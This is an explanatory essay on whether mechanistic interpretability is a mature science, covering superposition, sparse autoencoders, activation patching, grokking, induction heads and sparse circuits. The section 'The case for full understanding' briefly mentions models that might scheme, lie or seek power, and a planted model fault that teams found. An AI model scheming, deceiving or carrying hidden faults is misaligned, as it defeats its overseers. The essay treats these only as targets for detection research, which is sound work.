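# Is Mechanistic Interpretability a Mature Science or a Collection of Case Studies?

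## What the field studies and what a mature science would need

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal parts and computations of trained neural networks to explain their behaviour. A neural network is a very long arithmetic formula. Training sets the formula's constants, called weights, by repeatedly running it on example data and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the outputs. Engineers choose the layout of the formula and the training procedure, but not the individual weights. A company can therefore sell a network that translates Finnish or writes working code without knowing which calculations inside it produce the translations or the code.

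Mechanistic interpretability is usually compared to reverse engineering. A programmer who has only a compiled program, which most humans can't read, can sometimes reconstruct source code that does the same thing and that people can follow. Researchers try to do this with neural networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. Even if the translations so far are correct, they may not amount to a science. A hundred correct accounts of a hundred small behaviours could share concepts and support one another, but they could also be unrelated.

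### From activations to circuits

A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every token that could come next. It computes these scores through many layers of arithmetic. Each part of the network outputs a number or a list of numbers, called its activation. Activations change with the input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training.

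The neuron is the smallest part that people usually study. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. With that rule, a neuron that receives 2 and 1 through weights of 0.5 and −3 gets a sum of −2 and outputs 0. If the second input drops to 0, the neuron outputs 1.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, neurons work on one token position at a time, and attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives that position and every earlier one a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and copies in a mixture of their information in those proportions. Attention heads alternate with blocks of neurons, and each adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, from which later parts read. In *Understanding AI from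 the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this addition as central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers ask what each part contributed to the total.

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, and a network made only of these could be explained by cataloguing them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons for curves and for dog heads in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They also found one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images they generated by computer to excite this neuron as much as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common shape behind them. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network hard to interpret. If two neurons have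 five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

Researchers responded by looking for a better unit than the neuron. In a layer with two neurons, activations of 3 and 4 can be plotted as the point (3, 4) on a plane. A direction on that plane is a fixed weighting of the two neurons, for instance 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second. The direction's activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations, here 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The calculation is the same in real layers, which have thousands of neurons and so thousands of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and many researchers take it to be a direction of this kind.

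That definition is looser than it looks because researchers define "feature" differently. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features as the units that do not break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a human could name them. Barez and colleagues use the word for internal representations of human-interpretable concepts, and they expect that strengthening or weakening a feature will change the related behaviour. An indivisible direction that nobody can put into words is a feature under the first definition and at best a doubtful case under the second.

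A network might mix cats and cars in one neuron because it represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. This is now called the superposition hypothesis. Olah and colleagues traced a suggestive case in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car neuron that detects windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car signal is spread across a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. They named this superposition.

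Two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. When one feature is active at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1. Reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network then sets to zero. When two features are active together, each reads only 0.5. The arrangement therefore causes little error as long as features seldom occur together, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Researchers still dispute how far real language models work this way.

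If features do overlap, somebody has to pull them apart. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its first half turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list *z* that consists mostly of zeros. Its second half rebuilds *h* by adding up directions from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by its entry in *z*. Training in the standard version minimises

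$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector. The left-hand term punishes bad copies, the right-hand one punishes long recipes, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. For a layer of 1,000 neurons the dictionary might have 8,000 items; versions of the method that cap the number in use at any moment commonly allow between 32 and 150. An item in the dictionary is a latent. Meaning enters nowhere in the formula. Researchers attach a label such as "legal language" afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which the latent is most active, so a latent may or may not correspond to a feature that the network itself uses.

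A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, such as features and neurons, and their connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. In the standard example, a language model given the sequence A B C A B tends to predict C. Barez and colleagues describe the circuit behind this in small transformers that have attention heads and no neurons. At every position, a head in an early layer records which token came just before, so the position of C records that B preceded it. At the second B, a later head, known as an induction head, finds the position that recorded a preceding B and raises the score of the token there, C.

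Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe in *Mechanistic?* that some researchers want an explanation to run from input to output. Even the induction head explains only part of that process. A full account would also say how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the attended token to the prediction. Faithfulness is how closely a proposed circuit matches the behaviour of the full network, and measuring it takes experiments.

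### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest experiment, called ablation, is to remove a part of the network and see what breaks. Researchers overwrite the part's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the average is slightly better, because zero is an arbitrary value that the network may never produce in normal use.

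However, ablation doesn't show which information an activation carried. To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a model has to represent that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Removing an activation that carried any of these makes the answer worse. Activation patching is more selective because it copies an activation from one run of the network into another run whose input differs in one chosen respect.

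*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the procedure into three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one part of the model with the one saved from the clean run. After each run, the researcher measures the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome".

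Suppose this preference for Paris is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt, and 2 after the researcher patches one attention head. The corruption cost 4 points and the patch won back 3 of them:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%$$

Changing only this head's activation in the third run, which otherwise started from the Colosseum, restored 75% of the effect and moved the answer most of the way to Paris. This is causal evidence, which is much stronger than observing that the head is active whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up. So the activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and later parts of the network use it.

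The experiment shows that the head's clean activation is enough to restore much of the behaviour, but not whether the behaviour needs it, so we can't conclude that the head is responsible for three quarters of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two imaginary circuits. In the first, the answer requires both part A and part B. Patching a clean A into the corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, and patching B fails for the same reason, so the experiment misses both parts. The reverse experiment, which copies corrupted activations into the clean run, finds both. In the second circuit, either part is sufficient alone. Restoring either one therefore brings back the answer, while corrupting either one has no effect because the other still works. Real models also contain backup components. When researchers ablate certain attention heads in GPT-2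 small, an early language model from OpenAI, other heads partly compensate. One estimate put this kind of compensation at about 70% of the lost effect.

A part's position in the network also matters. In the clean run, a late part's output already reflects what earlier parts computed, so restoring it can restore the answer even if the key computation happened several layers earlier. For the same reason, the percentages for different parts need not add up to 100.

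What patching finds also depends on the choice of prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" identifies the parts of the model that distinguish Merkel from Biden. Any part that represents "the answer is a country" behaves identically in both runs, so the experiment cannot detect it, however important it is.

The choice of metric can also change the result. If Paris and Rome were the only possible answers, the scores in the example would give Paris a probability of about 95% in the clean run, 27% in the corrupted run and 88% in the patched run. Measured by probability, the same head restores about 90% of the effect. Zhang and Nanda found that such choices matter in practice when they looked for where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, recalls facts. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's name, the effect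 peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with another, as in the Colosseum example, the peak almost disappeared.

The ratio itself becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are close together. With scores of 3 and 2.9, a patched score of 3.1 would count as restoring 200%. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses the same ratio but keeps only pairs of prompts whose scores differ by more than 0.5. These problems don't discredit patching, but a result such as "75%" applies only to one part, one contrast and one metric, so two laboratories can get different numbers without either making a mistake.

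### Two research communities

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and *Zoom In*, which he wrote with colleagues at OpenAI, is the nearest thing the field has to a founding statement. It takes as its model early cell biology, when microscopes let people see cells long before they had a good theory of them. The first drawings of cells were qualitative but still important. Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the fundamental units of networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously; and similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks. They were following Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

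The essay supports its claims with evidence from curve detectors, neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges of a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons do detect curves. They generated images to excite the neurons, checked which photographs excited them, and tested them on artificial curves. They rotated images and found that as one neuron stopped responding, its neighbour started. They worked out from the incoming weights how the neurons detect curves, and checked that later neurons used the output as expected. Finally, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own explanation, and the result behaved much like the original.

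"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" proposed that the field follow natural science by treating a network as an object of investigation and making falsifiable claims about it. Somebody who understands a circuit, for example, should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. The paper acknowledged that meeting this standard means making much smaller claims than ones about what a whole model will do. Its support for its third claim, that similar features and circuits form across different networks, was thin. It cited curve detectors found in several image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, and described this evidence as anecdotal.

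Meanwhile, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the academic study of language by computer, were already looking inside language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a tradition that published focused analyses of networks from 2016 and had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. One of its main tools was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. Researchers learned that, without careful design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, which undermined the claim that probes revealed what a model had learned in training.

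Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a classifier's output is sensitive to. The contrast was real in computer vision, but when the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, others had already been studying neurons and attention heads in that field for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that from then on the newcomers differed mostly in culture. Many came from outside the discipline and worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, internet forums and chat servers, where academics did not look, and academics complained that their own results were being rediscovered. One popular guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

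The label has since spread to nearly everyone. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings of "mechanistic": research that establishes causal mechanisms inside a network, research on a model's internals of any kind, work from the newer community, and interpretability work in general. This ambiguity makes the field's size hard to measure. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found 23 items for 2024 that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning", against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". The smaller figure leaves out blog posts and relevant papers that don't contain the phrase.

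### Kuhn's phases and five tests of maturity

*Zoom In* also introduced the terms people use to debate the state of the field, which come from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry, a paradigm, Kuhn's central notion, gives scientists puzzles to solve and the tools for solving them. Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) describes the cycle that Kuhn proposed. Before a paradigm, a new field has no consensus on any theory or body of facts. Normal science begins once researchers settle on a dominant approach and use it to solve puzzles. The puzzles they can't solve, called anomalies, accumulate until researchers lose confidence in the approach. In the crisis that follows, they debate fundamental assumptions, turn to philosophy and try rival theories. If one theory handles the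 anomalies better, the consensus gradually shifts to it and normal science resumes.

Olah and colleagues thought in 2020 that interpretability was still at the first of these stages, because researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it, or how to judge the results. Bereska and Gavves took the same view in 2024, but Sharkey thinks the field has had a paradigm all along.

Kuhn's phases are a poor way to settle the argument on their own because they track agreement, and a community can agree on its concepts and methods while producing results that nobody can check or build on. Barez and colleagues propose grading each explanation on five qualities: whether it attributes the behaviour to the right parts of the model, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it holds when the random seed or wording changes, whether the parts really cause the behaviour, and whether it helps people.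 They write that shared evaluation of this sort is needed to get "from a collection of promising techniques into a cumulative scientific discipline". But their scheme grades single explanations, and a field could gather many good ones and still be only a collection. Judging the whole field takes broader tests, and five such tests cover most of what the two sides argue about.

1. **Agreed units.** Researchers share a view of what a network divides into, and two teams that analyse the same layer for the same purpose arrive at largely the same parts.
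2. **Claims that a test could refute.** An explanation rules out some experimental results in advance. It also has to beat its rivals: if several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence, the evidence has not singled one out, a problem known as identifiability.
3. **Independent replication.** Other people get the result too. Reproduction means rerunning the original code and data, which mainly catches errors and missing details. Replication means testing the same claim with fresh experiments, and is the more demanding check.
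4. **Results that carry over and combine.** A circuit from one model says something about the next model, and accounts of small behaviours fit together into accounts of larger ones. Olah and colleagues saw what was at stake here: if every species had a wholly unrelated anatomy, they asked, would anyone seriously study more than humans and a few domestic animals?
5. **Measurable progress.** Newer methods do better than older ones on a measure that people fixed beforehand. They also beat a baseline, meaning a simpler method that a new one must outdo to show its worth. The history of probes is a warning about what happens without one.

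A field doesn't have to pass all of these tests at once. For example, Schwann correctly identified the cell as the basic unit of living things but was wrong about where cells come from.

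## The view that the field is a science with a paradigm and accumulating results

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often call their field pre-paradigmatic, which puts it at the first of Kuhn's stages of scientific development. Sharkey, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks this is wrong because, in his view, the field took nearly all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience, which models how brains process information, and from connectionism, which uses simple neural networks to study the mind.

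### An inherited paradigm

Neuroscientists and connectionists already believed that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can share the same neurons by adding together. They also had the methods. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what single neurons in the brain specialise in by looking for what excited them most, and interpretability researchers do the same when they search a dataset for the inputs that most activate an artificial neuron. They also ablate parts of a network, much as neuroscientists burn or cool a patch of brain. The standard for a publishable result carried over too. A 2005 paper reported a neuron in a human brain that responds to Jennifer Aniston, and a 2021 paper reported an artificial neuron that responds to Donald Trump.

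Sharkey sees two smaller paradigms, or "waves," within this one. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people in machine learning doubted that trained networks had any orderly internal structure, so it was enough to find and document some. This wave ended because researchers expected each neuron to have one meaning and had no way to deal with polysemantic neurons. The second began in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues studied superposition closely in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Researchers soon settled on sparse autoencoders as the remedy and shifted their focus from neurons to directions.

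The second wave has its own anomalies, including the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey dates a new crisis to 2025, when Smith and colleagues published disappointing results from using autoencoder latents for practical tasks. One possible successor is parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations, though Sharkey is careful not to call it a third wave yet.

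On this view, if the field is in crisis, it must have had a paradigm to lose confidence in. A polysemantic neuron is a problem only for researchers who expected each neuron to have a single meaning, and people who gather facts at random have no such expectation.

This is a good point, but the history also poses a problem for it. Neuroscientists had known about neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998, about twenty years before Chris Olah stressed the trouble they cause in artificial networks. Sharkey calls this gap a "curious deviation". If the field had really inherited its paradigm from neuroscience, it shouldn't have been thrown into crisis by something neuroscientists already knew.

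Daniel Tan had already raised a counterargument in *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024). He recalled a thought experiment in which neuroscientists apply their methods to a microprocessor, a device that engineers understand completely. They damage parts of it and watch what fails, which is roughly what ablation does, and learn almost nothing about how it is organised. If so, inheriting neuroscience's methods may not be much of an advantage.

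Adam Shai made a related objection in a comment on Sharkey's essay. Sharkey had admitted that computational neuroscience has made slow progress and blamed the difficulty of experimenting on brains. Shai pointed out that experiments on language models are easy, yet the inherited approach has not got very far with them either, which is weak evidence that the framework is wrong. Sharkey answered that the right framework may well be close to current ideas, and that the slow pace of neuroscience doesn't indicate how far from them to look.

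Shai also suspected that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" just mean that the field has no good paradigm. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what else to call a field with "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the parts that matter. Sharkey conceded to Shai that the distinction probably makes little difference to what researchers should do.

The original essay makes the larger concession that whether the field has a paradigm depends on how one classifies it. It has one as a branch of neuroscience, but as a branch of machine learning, where its researchers still have to win recognition and establish an agreed set of facts, it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic". This leaves the claim that researchers share a set of starting assumptions. They could share those without having discovered anything, so the view that the field is a science has to rest mainly on its results.

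### How a small network learned to add

The most complete of these results is about addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 is 150 − 113, or 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorised these, getting all of them right while failing on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right too. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

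The team then worked out the method the network had learned. The network first turns each number into a position on each of several dials. On one of the dials, the hand moves 14/113 of a full turn for each unit, so 100 puts it at 140.2° and 50 puts it at 70.1°, ignoring complete turns. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of the hand's tip. For 100 these are −0.768 and 0.640, and for 50 they are 0.341 and 0.940.

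Adding two numbers now means adding two angles. The network has only the coordinates, but trigonometry provides a way to get from the old coordinates to the new ones. With $w = 2\pi \times 14/113$,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For a = 100 and b = 50, these come to −0.864 and −0.504, which are the coordinates of a hand at 210.3°.

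Finally, the network compares this hand with the position of every possible answer c:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the two hands point the same way. The number 37 is also at 210.3°, so the correct answer scores 1.

One dial isn't enough. Eight steps of 14/113 make 112/113 of a turn, so 45 lands almost exactly where 37 does and scores 0.998. The network uses five dials, whose hands move 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn per unit, and adds up their scores. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five, though a wrong answer can come close on some of them.

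| Dial (113ths of a turn per unit) | Score for 37 | Score for 38 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The table gives the dials equal weight, while the trained network weights them somewhat differently.

Few explanations of any network have passed tests as severe as this one has. The tests matter because it would be easy to invent such an account and find periodic-looking neurons to support it. Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the network's output scores except the waves that belong to the five dials. The network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell by 70%, which means the discarded parts were noise. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse. They also replaced 433 of the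 512 neurons with the simple formulas their account predicted, and the loss rose by only 3%.

The explanation also accounted for something it wasn't designed to explain, the network's sudden improvement on unseen sums. The team repeated the ablations on copies of the network saved at different points in training, and watched the dials form. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. It built the dials between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its performance on unseen sums hardly changed. Performance jumped only after that, when the network shed the memorised answers. The sudden jump therefore came at the end of a gradual process that didn't show in the network's performance. The team still couldn't predict when such a jump would come.

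Later studies have built on this work, with one finding providing the tool for the next, as happens when results accumulate in a science. Two of the original team, Neel Nanda and Lawrence Chan, replicated the result for addition modulo 113 with Bilal Chughtai in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). Multiplication looked harder, because the same analysis produced a mess of frequencies and suggested that the network used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the analysis. Multiplying powers of the same number only requires adding their exponents, and every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113. Relabelling each number by its exponent revealed a few clean frequencies, and the network turned out to be adding the exponents.

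The results don't all agree, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports in its related work that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different circuit for the same sums. It proposes that these circuits share an algorithm at a more abstract level. Researchers still dispute which algorithm networks learn for other operations of this kind.

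### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, occur in models that people use, whereas a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 serves no practical purpose. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by a test on random tokens repeated in the same order. The tokens are random, so a head can't pass by predicting words that usually occur together.

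The team at Anthropic suspected that these heads explain much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has already read. They measured this ability by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. In 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, the ability appeared abruptly and early in training. Before the change, the models gave the correct 500th token at most about 1.2 times the probability they gave the correct 50th, on a geometric average. Afterwards the figure was about 1.5. Induction heads formed in the same short period.

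Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. An induction head normally needs two layers, because one head has to record the previous token before another can search for it. One-layer models never formed induction heads and never gained much in-context learning. The team then changed the design so that a single layer could do both jobs. One-layer models improved, and deeper ones improved earlier than before, as expected if induction heads were responsible. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning.

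They had no ablations for their largest models and rated the evidence there as only correlational. Later researchers have filled some of this gap. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on the induction test, where a random head would score about 0.01. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by giving each one 500 random words and then repeating a word from the middle. Most of the models favoured the word that had followed it the first time.

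Removing the 100 strongest induction heads greatly reduced this preference, while removing 100 other heads usually increased it. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the probability of the next word in the list was 0.4% with one induction head removed and 0.02% with 100 removed. But Llama barely showed the preference to begin with, and although the mechanism recurs across models, Bajaj and colleagues found that the heads' strength and location varied considerably.

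The induction head has also led to something like a law. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, wanted to know when the heads form. They found that it depends on the batch size *B*, the number of text passages that a model processes between adjustments to its weights, and on the context size *C*, the length of each passage in tokens. The number of adjustments before the heads appear is roughly

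$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

With batches of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the equation predicts the change after about 2,800 adjustments, or 46 million tokens of text. Doubling the batch size lowers this to about 2,200 adjustments, though the model will have processed more text by then. Model size made no significant difference. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed amounts of text correlated at 0.986. The equation doesn't explain why its exponents are 0.37 and 0.62, so it is closer to a good rule of thumb than to a theory. Still, it predicts when an abrupt change will happen inside a network, which nobody could do for grokking in 2023.

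The broader claim of 2022 has held up less well. "In-context learning" can also mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as translating a word after seeing ten translations. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this kind of learning in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Only a few heads do both jobs. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy.

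The earlier researchers used a different measure, and by that measure induction heads do matter more in most of the larger models. The outcome also depends on the task and the model's design. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing induction heads from two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reduced their performance on an artificial prediction task to chance. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied one model that gained layers during training and one that reused its layers, and found that in both, induction heads ended up mattering more than function-vector heads for tokens late in a long text.

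Olsson and colleagues called their hypothesis preliminary and made it specific enough for others to test, and the tests narrowed it. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads, which make up the rival mechanism, start out in training as induction heads. Corrections like these are better evidence of a working science than agreement would be, even though the narrowing could be read as a failed generalisation.

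### The case for full understanding

Some researchers conclude from results like these that the field should keep trying to understand networks completely. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued for this in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, when others were turning to more modest goals. Gao compares the choice to two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can print a few values, guess, and try again, or they can open a debugger, see everything at once and discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects the fuller view to matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from today's, so a safety technique that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

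Gao answers the objection that the goal is too vague by arguing that researchers can measure their progress towards it. They can check whether an explanation predicts when a feature will be active, and whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao admits that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest versions of these tests, and takes this to mean that there is plenty of room to improve. These scores also mean that no explanation of a language model yet meets the field's own highest standard.

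Gao's main example of progress is an experiment with sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. In an ordinary model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, which left each neuron with a handful of connections.

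They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as they could while it still performed well. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall performance. When they deleted only the circuit, the model failed at the task.

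The whole circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections, and it took about a day's work to understand. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects that a token is an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, at the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, so the model closes the quotation with the matching mark.

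The best test is a circuit for closing brackets in a model that Gao and colleagues had made sparse. In Python a list begins with an opening square bracket, and a list inside another list needs two brackets to close. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, rather than counting the brackets, and closes both lists if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, and the model correctly closes both lists. The same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, and it closes only one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this circuit that the model would make mistakes on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes, so reading the circuit of a sparse model had revealed a flaw in models that were not sparse.

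Gao compares the new circuits with one that other researchers found in 2022 for a behaviour of similar complexity. The 2022 circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the blocks of neurons unexplained. The new circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, Gao concedes that the comparison is harder because the 2022 team studied an existing model, while Gao's team trained new ones to be easy to read.

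In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that interpretability research needs to move quickly because the understanding of AI is in a race with its capabilities. The aim is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, along with many other faults. Amodei would bet strongly that such a scan will exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

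The essay's evidence is the pace of discovery. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet, and had traced how a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million are a small fraction. Anthropic also sells AI models and planned to use interpretability as a commercial advantage. The goal for 2027 looks optimistic now that the year is only weeks away. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to detect the dangerous failures that other methods miss.

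### From small models to large ones

An obvious objection is that the clearest successes come from networks that are tiny or were trained to be understandable. The adding network has one layer and only adds. A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to reach the frontier. They have had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they chose the three circuits they studied by hand because these looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models have a meaning of their own, but that the same isn't true of ordinary models.

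Gao replies that small models can serve as model organisms, just as simple animals help biologists understand complicated ones. If networks of every kind tend to develop the same sort of parts, researchers who fully understood a small model would know what to look for in a large one. Gao next aims for a model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, that people can understand from end to end, and expects them to learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is making a similar long-term bet. Its executive director wrote in *Returning to ARC* that it would concentrate on finding mechanistic explanations of how networks behave.

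There is some evidence for this reply. Researchers first found induction heads in two-layer models and later in models with billions of parameters. The trick with long lists worked on ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and transferred the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, and they call these results preliminary.

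The history of induction heads also shows how the reply can fail. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for learning from examples. The gap between them appeared only in larger models. Someone generalising from the small model would have correctly expected to find induction heads in large ones, but would have misjudged how much they contribute to learning from examples.

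A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is possible. The commenter argued that AI systems absorb more detail from the world than any person can hold in mind, and that being sure of an answer about one part of a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Gao thinks the project might turn out to be impossible but that the reward justifies the bet.

The field has one nearly complete explanation, of a network that only does addition, and one mechanism that recurs in many language models but accounts for only part of what they do. It doesn't yet have a complete explanation of anything a large model does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such an explanation may not exist, because capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

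## The view that the field is a collection of case studies

People who see mechanistic interpretability as a collection of case studies can accept all of its results, including that the adding network uses dials and that induction heads turn up in model after model. They object that most findings concern one behaviour in one network, and that someone who has learned a hundred of them is hardly better prepared for the next. The fairest way to test this objection is to examine a finding that researchers regard as a success.

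### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the attention heads that produce this answer. These heads form the 2022 circuit that Gao compared with the much smaller circuits in sparse models.

They built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. As in the Eiffel Tower example, they measured a difference, here the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

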